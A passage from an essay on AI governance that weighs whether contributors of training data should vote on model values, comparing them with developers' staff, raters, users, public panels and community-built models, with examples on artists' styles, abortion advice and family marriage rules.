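| Employees in Germany | Customers and foreign staff | Employees' and shareholders' | Customers can usually buy elsewhere, but foreign staff would have to change jobs |

The objection that contributors are unrepresentative is strongest when they mainly decide what happens to other people. When creditor governments set the terms of a loan, their interests may differ sharply from those of the teachers whose salaries the borrower will cut. But when those governments decide how much of their own money to contribute, it hardly matters that they don't resemble the borrowers.

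The complaint is also stronger if the ability to contribute depends on wealth or past exclusion. If earlier decisions left someone too poor to pay a poll tax, she would lose her say over later decisions, including whether to abolish the tax. Wikipedia requires time instead of money, which is fairer but not neutral, because a woman who works two jobs and looks after her parents will probably never make 300 edits.

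Outsiders who can leave have some control without a vote, and a bad decision harms them less. A holidaymaker who dislikes TUI can book with someone else. A government about to run out of foreign currency can in theory refuse the IMF's terms, but it may then be unable to import fuel or medicine.

These considerations apply to individual decisions more than to whole institutions. A car worker's vote on shift patterns is easy to defend even if her vote on the brakes is not. Contributors can also define their own affairs too broadly, as a taxpayer might if he thought every law was his business because his taxes help enforce it. One check is to ask who would be harmed most by a wrong decision. If that person is usually an outsider, the contributors are deciding for others.

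### An artist's style and a question about abortion

A developer might have to decide whether its image model will draw a poster in the style of a living illustrator whom the user names. This is close to a decision about her working conditions, because she may lose commissions or find her name attached to pictures she would never have drawn. A user who can't get the poster also loses something, but he can ask for a different style or hire her. Illustrators don't need to resemble the users of image models to have the leading say in such a rule, any more than car workers need to resemble drivers to negotiate their shifts.

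The electorate should still be living artists, whether or not their pictures are in the training data. But a vote might not be the best method, because a majority could ban all imitation even though some illustrators would happily license their style for a fee. It would be better to let each artist decide how her own name may be used, and to vote only on shared questions, such as what the model does when an artist hasn't stated a preference.

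The breadth of the rule also matters. Copyright generally leaves style free for others to use, so a student can paint like the painters she admires. If illustrators voted to stop a model from making any picture in loose watercolour, they would restrict everyone who likes watercolour, including artists whose work isn't in the training data and who use the model to sketch ideas. The vote would then set conditions for outsiders, and the objection that the voters are unrepresentative would apply again.

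A model's answers on abortion are very different. Suppose a 19-year-old who doesn't want to be pregnant asks a chatbot what her options are. The developer has to decide whether the model raises moral objections she didn't ask about, how it treats the law where she lives, and what it says if she asks whether abortion is wrong. The model learned to discuss abortion from text by doctors, priests, campaigners, reporters and anonymous forum posters. Its answer hardly affects their work, but it may affect the rest of the woman's life, and many people believe that it also affects a child who can't speak for itself.

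Past exclusion affects who has written about abortion. Where abortion is a crime, a woman who has had one takes a risk if she describes it online, even under a false name, while officials and religious leaders in the same country can publish their views freely. A vote among contributors would repeat that imbalance, and giving extra weight to authors from her country might increase those officials' influence most.

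A user can switch to another chatbot, but this is less useful than it looks. She may not know that the first one left anything out, and the alternatives may be similar. Haslett and colleagues found that even Chinese models lean towards American moral views.

The voting rules could make this problem worse. If developers allocated votes by tokens contributed and required 85% of the vote for any change, as the IMF does for changes to quotas, a group of publishers with 16% of the tokens could keep an old rule on abortion in force even if everyone else voted to change it. They could also block any change to how votes are counted.

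Some parts of the answer shouldn't be put to any vote. How late in pregnancy a drug is safe is a medical question, and a vote by authors or the general public can't change the facts. The developer should ask a doctor, whether or not her articles are in the training data.

Contributors still keep a narrow say here. Women who described their abortions on a private forum, for example, should be able to refuse to let a model train on those posts or repeat their details.

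### Contributors who never joined

All four institutions differ from training data in how people become contributors. An editor creates an account and an employee signs a contract. Governments apply to join the IMF and can withdraw from it. Most of the people whose writing is in a pretraining corpus never signed up to contribute, and many don't know that their writing is in it.

Taxpayers are the closest match, because most of them didn't choose to contribute either. Mill thought compulsion strengthened a person's claim to a say. If the state can make a man pay, fight and obey, he wrote, it should have to tell him what for and ask for his consent. An author whose work a developer took without asking could use this argument to claim a say over her own writing. But Mill's citizen also has to live under the laws his taxes pay for, whereas an author may never encounter the model's rule on abortion.

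Another part of Mill's reasoning counts against giving contributors a say. He wanted taxpayers to control spending because they pay for waste, and he objected to separating control from "the interest in its beneficial exercise". Government creditors can lose money if the IMF lends badly, and workers can lose their jobs if the board makes a mistake. Authors have already made their contribution and can't lose it again if the model gives a pregnant teenager poor advice. By Mill's reasoning, they would have control without the interest that justifies it.

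The four institutions also have ways to end a person's right to vote. Employees lose theirs when they leave the company, and editors lose theirs if they stop editing. Developers, however, can keep training new models on a forum post from 2009. Organisers would have to either let the electorate keep growing or set an expiry date unrelated to whether developers still use the work.

A vote also needs a list of eligible voters. The IMF has a list of its members, and a company has a payroll. Wikipedia records edits by account, so it can check whether someone qualifies to vote without asking for a real name, although candidates in 2025 had to give theirs and prove their identity. Its editors are therefore one of the few large groups of training-data authors whom an organiser could find and invite to vote. Judging by past elections, several thousand of them would take part.

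Most of the web has no such record. An organiser could easily find publishers and established novelists, but not the people who argued about abortion or mixed marriages under names they have since dropped. A vote among identifiable contributors would be less representative than a vote among all contributors, and it would leave out many who wrote from experience. This problem affects the rule on artists' styles much less, because illustrators who sell their work usually put their names on it, and an artist who wants a model to stop imitating her can come forward.

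## Other groups that shape AI values, and ways to combine them

Supporters of giving authors a say in AI values could accept that authors are unrepresentative, but point out that the people who set those values now are unelected and may resemble the world's population even less. A vote among millions of writers, even a skewed one, might therefore be fairer than a decision by a few dozen employees.

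The strength of this comparative reply depends on who has power over AI values now. Developers' staff have most of it. Paid raters, users and panels of the public have some influence, though usually less than you would expect from their numbers.

### Staff and users

Anthropic trains its Claude models with a document it calls a constitution. In *Claude's new constitution*, the company describes it as "the final authority" on how it wants Claude to behave. The current text, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), lists five people as authors, along with several Claude models and many unnamed contributors, and thanks outside reviewers. According to the online version of *Claude's constitution*, Amanda Askell wrote most of it.

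OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says any employee may propose a change, dozens of people have written parts of the text, and staff from across the company approve the final version. Public feedback is one of several things they consider.

Companies hire the people who write these documents for their skills, so there is no reason to expect them to resemble the public. But there is little direct evidence about their opinions. In the US survey, AI practitioners rated responsible-AI values as less important than the public did, although it wasn't a survey of the people who write these documents.

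Users have a different kind of power, because they can change how a model answers them. OpenAI's Model Spec lets users and the businesses that build on OpenAI's models change defaults, but nobody outside OpenAI can override the hard rules. The mother could tell the chatbot to answer from within her family's faith, and it might well do so. That gives her more control over her own conversation than a single vote among millions would. Her daughter doesn't get this control, because she can't change the settings on her mother's phone.

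Users can also complain or leave, and OpenAI lists complaints among the usual causes of changes to the Spec. But the users who complain are self-selected, like people who write online.

### What the choice of raters changes

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) note in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that developers have often relied on crowdworkers, tech workers and university students as raters.

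Ali, Zhao and colleagues trained models on the ratings of different groups to find out how much the choice of raters matters (*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 2026). They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. Each person read five exchanges on gender-related subjects and scored the model's reply in each on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, producing 27,375 ratings in total. The replies came from a model without safety filtering, so that raters would see some bad ones.

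People who read the same reply gave it different scores about 85% of the time. Men rated replies as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did. Conservatives also found more emotional awareness than liberals did. The percentages for these group differences come from a type of regression that normally measures odds, so the 18% probably means that men had 18% lower odds of giving a higher toxicity score, not that their scores were 18% lower.

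The team then trained separate copies of seven small models on equal numbers of ratings from each of the two groups being compared. Copies trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than copies trained on men's. Using liberals' ratings instead of conservatives', or White people's instead of Black people's, raised emotional awareness by about 5 points.

That last result shows that changing the raters changes the model, but it doesn't show that White liberals are the best judges of feelings. Another model, GPT-4o mini, did the scoring, and its scores reflect a particular standard of emotional awareness. They agreed with human experts' scores 85% of the time, but the experts' scores reflect a standard too.

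Decisions that staff normally make had larger effects. Compared with no training, toxicity fell by 24.2 points when the team trained models on every individual rating, but by 15.8 points when it used only the majority's verdict on each reply. This 8.4-point difference is more than twice the difference between women's and men's ratings. The number of examples probably explains little of it. Keeping every rating gives a model about three times as many examples, but averaging the ratings, which leaves only one score per reply, still reduced toxicity by 22.9 points. Whoever decides how to combine the ratings may therefore influence a model more than the raters do.

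These are small models, and the raters came from two rich countries. Ali and colleagues also had too few conservatives and older people. Their raters weren't chosen for having written training data, so the results can't show what contributors to that data would change. But the results do support part of premise 3 by showing that a group's make-up can affect a model's behaviour even when the group only supplies feedback.

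### Panels of the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, let members of the public write a set of principles for a language model. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe recruiting 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers couldn't set a target for race because the survey company's tools didn't track it.

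They also turned away anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family. In a trial without this filter, they had problems with the data even after trying to explain the subject to participants. They assumed the filter wouldn't bias the sample much because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023, though that figure also implies that a large minority hadn't.

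Participants used a version of Polis, an online tool where people write short statements and vote on each other's. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they thought irrelevant to training, which left 275.

To choose among these, they sorted participants by their votes into two opinion groups, containing roughly two thirds and one third of participants. They scored each statement by multiplying the estimated chance that a member of one group would agree with it by the chance that a member of the other would. A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to be included. If 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agreed with a statement, about 79% of all participants would support it, but it would score only 0.475 and be excluded.

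*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects a minority only if its members vote alike on enough statements to form one of the groups. Suppose 3% of participants, spread across both groups, belonged to a religion that restricts whom its members may marry. Even if they all rejected a statement about marriage, they would lower agreement in each group by only about 3 points.

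The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own. The public's model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. It tended to reframe contentious topics positively where the other model refused to answer. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles.

OpenAI ran something similar two years later, after the pilot studies it mentions in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports recruiting about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. All of them had to be able to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts.

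About 80% of the time, the participants' rankings agreed with those of a model that OpenAI had told to apply the Model Spec. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual content or criticism of conspiracy theories. Researchers turned some of these disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, put off others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

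The reviewers had some good reasons for not simply following the rankings. For instance, they considered whether a permissive rule could enable mass manipulation, a risk that participants couldn't see when judging one conversation at a time. But the panel was advisory, because OpenAI chose the questions and kept the final decision. OpenAI also says it is less likely to change a rule the more authority the rule has, so the public has the least influence over the rules that are hardest to override.

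### How much a panel's make-up matters

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed 1,500 open-ended responses from PRISM, an earlier survey of English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries. Participants had described in a few sentences how an AI should behave.

Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. Even people who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted expert sources, others wanted every side of an argument, and a few wanted unpopular views that they thought models were suppressing. Of the 229 people who mentioned whether a model should seem human, 131 wanted it to and 76 didn't. Of the 162 who mentioned guardrails, 106 were in favour and 38 against.

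Another 265 people, or 18% of the sample, didn't want an AI to influence its users, many because they preferred to make their own decisions. Some of them would presumably want the model only to list considerations for the mother. Only five people asked for a devout AI, and one mentioned honouring elders. That is weak evidence that few people care about tradition, since participants wrote whatever came to mind first. The sample also covered Africa, South America and Asia poorly, despite the number of countries.

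The counts are rough, because two people who coded the same answers agreed only moderately. But they suggest that the make-up of a panel would matter much more for some rules than for others. For example, a panel of programmers and a panel of farmers would probably both ask for the truth, but they might disagree about guardrails.

Demographic differences don't always have a large effect on a panel's overall views, either. After adjusting for other factors, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that men were 12.5 percentage points less likely than women to ask for a helpful, caring manner. If a panel went from 50% men to 71%, Reddit's share in 2016, this difference would lower overall support by less than 3 points. The analysis was exploratory, so the 12.5-point estimate could be wrong.

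| Group | Size | How people get in | Known or likely skew | Power over the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' staff | Dozens of writers at OpenAI, five named authors of Claude's constitution | The company hires them | Skills and employer, with little evidence on their opinions | They make the final decision |
| Paid raters | 1,095 in the experiment by Ali and colleagues | They sign up for paid tasks | Often crowdworkers, tech workers and students | They score answers that others have chosen |
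| Users | Possibly billions | They choose a product | Online, and different for each product | They can change defaults for themselves, complain or leave |
| Public panels | About 1,000 people each | Organisers invite and screen them | Americans familiar with AI in 2023, English readers in 2025 | They advise |
| Contributors | Unknown but very large | They published something a developer used | English, rich countries, and probably arts and media work | Almost none |

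### How far the comparison helps contributors

Calling contributors unrepresentative is a poor defense of the present arrangement, because the developers' staff are less representative. Authors live in far more countries than the staff of two San Francisco companies and have a much wider range of jobs. Most also have no salary or shares that depend on the developer's success. If a company let them vote on its rules, they would probably raise objections that its staff had not thought of.

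Contributors still wouldn't necessarily choose better rules. In the invented example earlier, 33% of the population and 64% of contributors supported a rule. Suppose 70% of the staff also support it. Contributors are then slightly closer to the public than the staff are, but both groups would adopt a rule that two thirds of people oppose. Asking both groups wouldn't help, because they err in the same direction. Support in a random panel of 100 people would typically be within about 5 points of the public's 33%, and would almost never reach a majority.

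If only 40% of the staff had supported the rule, replacing them with contributors would have made the result worse. So either group could produce the better result on a particular question.

The reply also omits options other than giving contributors a say and keeping the present arrangement. Companies have twice recruited panels of about 1,000 people, whereas most authors would be hard to find. A company willing to share power with contributors could more easily share it with a random panel.

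This answer fails in one situation. Contributors who can withhold data may be able to force a developer to give up some control, which the mother and daughter can't do, so a contributor vote might be the only improvement available. Even then, a writers' guild with that much leverage could demand a random panel instead of seats for its own members. The public data trust that Chan and colleagues propose has a similar aim, since its trustees would use data to bargain on the public's behalf.

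### A random panel with no special place for authors

The simplest alternative is a panel chosen by lot from everyone a model might affect. Authors would have the same chance of selection as anyone else. If a tenth of the population had written something in the training data, a panel of 100 would include about ten authors.

This design accepts premise 4 for rules about how a model treats other people. Premise 3 doesn't apply to it, because nobody votes as a contributor. A panel with binding powers would give the mother and daughter the same standing as a novelist, which none of the contributor electorates can do.

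The remaining skew comes from who hears about the panel, who qualifies and who agrees to serve. The filters that Anthropic and OpenAI used would exclude many people worldwide. *Conditional Values* (2026) uses provisional data from the latest World Values Survey, in which about 12% of respondents in 24 countries (4,730 of 40,960) said they hadn't heard of AI. Those countries aren't a random sample of the world, so the global share could be higher or lower. A screening question about AI would exclude everyone who hasn't heard of it, even though a relative might still ask a chatbot about their marriages.

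Dropping the filter alone would repeat the problem Huang and colleagues had in their trial. An organiser would need to give members time, a briefing in their own language, and somebody to answer their questions. Pay would help too, because a mother who loses a day's wages by attending is likely to refuse. People who accept would still tend to have more free time and more interest in public affairs than those who refuse. Reweighting could correct for their age or education but not for their willingness to take part.

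A random panel can also miss small groups by chance. If 1% of people belong to a religious minority, a random panel of 100 has about a 37% chance of including none of them. The panel could hear from such groups before it votes, and it could bar a majority from overturning some protections, such as a rule against insulting anyone's faith.

A random panel also doesn't answer authors' complaints about consent, because its members could overrule a photographer on the use of her own pictures.

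### A contributor body beside a population panel

A developer could set up two bodies. One would represent contributors and decide matters such as payment, credit and the terms for using their work. The other would be a randomly selected panel with power over how the model treats people. The panel would decide the marriage rule, though contributors could send it evidence or arguments.

The arrangement answers premise 3 if the contributor body can't impose its views outside its own affairs. It is also consistent with the part of premise 4 that still holds, since affected people decide what happens to them and authors decide what happens to their work.

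A group with a veto can easily end up governing. Suppose that any change needs the agreement of both the panel and the contributors, and that the marriage rule has 33% support in the population and 64% among contributors. If the rule is already in force, the panel would vote to abolish it, but the contributors could save it. If somebody proposes it as a new rule, the panel could block it. A double veto therefore protects whatever the staff wrote first. It would be safer to let contributors ask for a second vote after a delay, and then let the panel's decision stand.

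Some decisions belong to both bodies, such as what to do when the members of the rare-disease forum want to withdraw their posts. The developer shouldn't decide which body hears the case, because it could choose the one likely to agree with it. An outside arbitrator could decide instead, or the two bodies could appoint a joint committee.

The contributor body would over-represent publishers, guilds and others who are easy to find. Choosing paid members by lot from identifiable contributors would stop guild officers from taking all the seats, but it would still leave out anonymous authors. That omission matters less when the body is negotiating credit for novelists than when it claims to speak for everyone whose writing is in the corpus.

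### A say over one's own work

A narrower design would let each contributor decide how developers may use her work, but give contributors as a group no power over anything else. This greatly weakens premises 3 and 4 together, because an author's vote would not decide what a chatbot tells someone else's daughter.

A single yes-or-no question about consent to AI training isn't enough, because people's answers can depend on who trains the model. Ding, Jäger and colleagues (2024), in *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice*, asked singers in the choirs that recorded songs for the Serpentine gallery about different uses of the recordings. Only 4% were uncomfortable with the exhibition's two artists training a model on the recordings, while over 25% were uncomfortable with people outside the project doing so.

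The singers also thought of the recordings as something they had made together. More than 92% were interested in credit for their choir, compared with 34% for themselves. It makes sense for a choir to decide some things as a group, since one singer can't easily remove her voice from the choir's recordings.

But group decisions again raised the problem of who volunteers. Of the hundreds of singers in the project, only 37 voted in a poll on licence terms. About 90% of them, or around 33 people, supported sharing the recordings with people who follow the licence. Two of the three opinion groups opposed public sharing and commercial use. The organisers treated the results as guidance for their negotiations with AI developers, which seems right for a vote of that size. The gallery's own company, rather than the choirs, would sign the contracts.

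Individual writers can also change a model by withdrawing their work, without anyone voting on its rules. Suppose 60 of every 100 documents about marriage stress a daughter's choice and 40 stress her family's tradition. If writers withdraw half of the first group but only a tenth of the second, 30 documents stressing choice and 36 stressing tradition remain. Professional writers are more likely than forum posters to know that they can refuse, so withdrawals could skew the data further. The developer might correct for this in post-training, but its staff would decide how.

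Under this design, the staff still control the marriage rule unless something else changes. The design answers the authors' complaint about consent and most of the objection to giving contributors a say, but families have no more influence than before.

### Models that communities build for themselves

The gap between a model's contributors and the people it affects would shrink if a community trained the model on its own work for its own use. Guo, Schnitzler and Gero (2026), in *Seed Bank, Co-op, Stoop Swap*, asked over a hundred creative writers in four online workshops to imagine a language model that writers ran for themselves and to compare it with other things people run together. The writers came up with 259 comparisons, including a community garden, a church and a compost pile.

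In most of these schemes, the people who supplied the text also ran and used the model. Many wanted contributors to have to renew their consent from time to time, and some wanted a model that gradually forgot old material. They often preferred small models that could run on their own computers. Most cared less about payment than about credit, access to the model, or recognising their influence on its writing.

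Of the four designs, only this one answers premise 1 directly. If the same 50 novelists write the training data and use the model, they can't be unrepresentative of its users. Premise 4 also matters much less if the model affects hardly anyone else. A novelist who uses it to draft a villain's dialogue may produce a book that some readers dislike, but those readers don't need a vote on the model's style.

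Communities still have insiders and outsiders. The writers worried about who would be allowed to contribute, because they expected contributors to shape the model's values. Yet several groups disliked formal membership rules. Those who discussed churches imagined that anyone could join but that people with different values would tend to leave. Such a community may look united mainly because people who disagreed have left.

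The worksh
ops also had a skewed sample. Guo and colleagues, working mostly from the United States, recruited unpaid volunteers through their universities, writers' organisations and personal contacts. A little over half of the participants had already used language models in their writing, and the researchers acknowledge that writers who strongly oppose AI might want something different. They deliberately collected little demographic information, so nobody can check how closely the group resembled writers in general. They also didn't build a model, so the ideas haven't been tested in a real dispute over money or a member's request to withdraw her work.

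A small community would probably have too little text to train a capable model from scratch. If it adapted a commercial model, that model would keep some values from authors outside the community and from a developer the community doesn't control. The community could change the model's tone fairly easily but might not notice its deeper assumptions about families or freedom.

The design also works less well when a model gives advice about other people. Suppose a congregation in Lahore trains a model on its own sermons and letters, and only its members use it. The contributors and users are then almost the same people. But if a mother in the congregation asks about the marriage of her daughter, who has stopped attending, the advice may come from a model that reflects only the people who stayed. The congregation could give the daughter a say in the model's rules, but the reason would have to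 be that the advice affects her, since she wrote none of the sermons.
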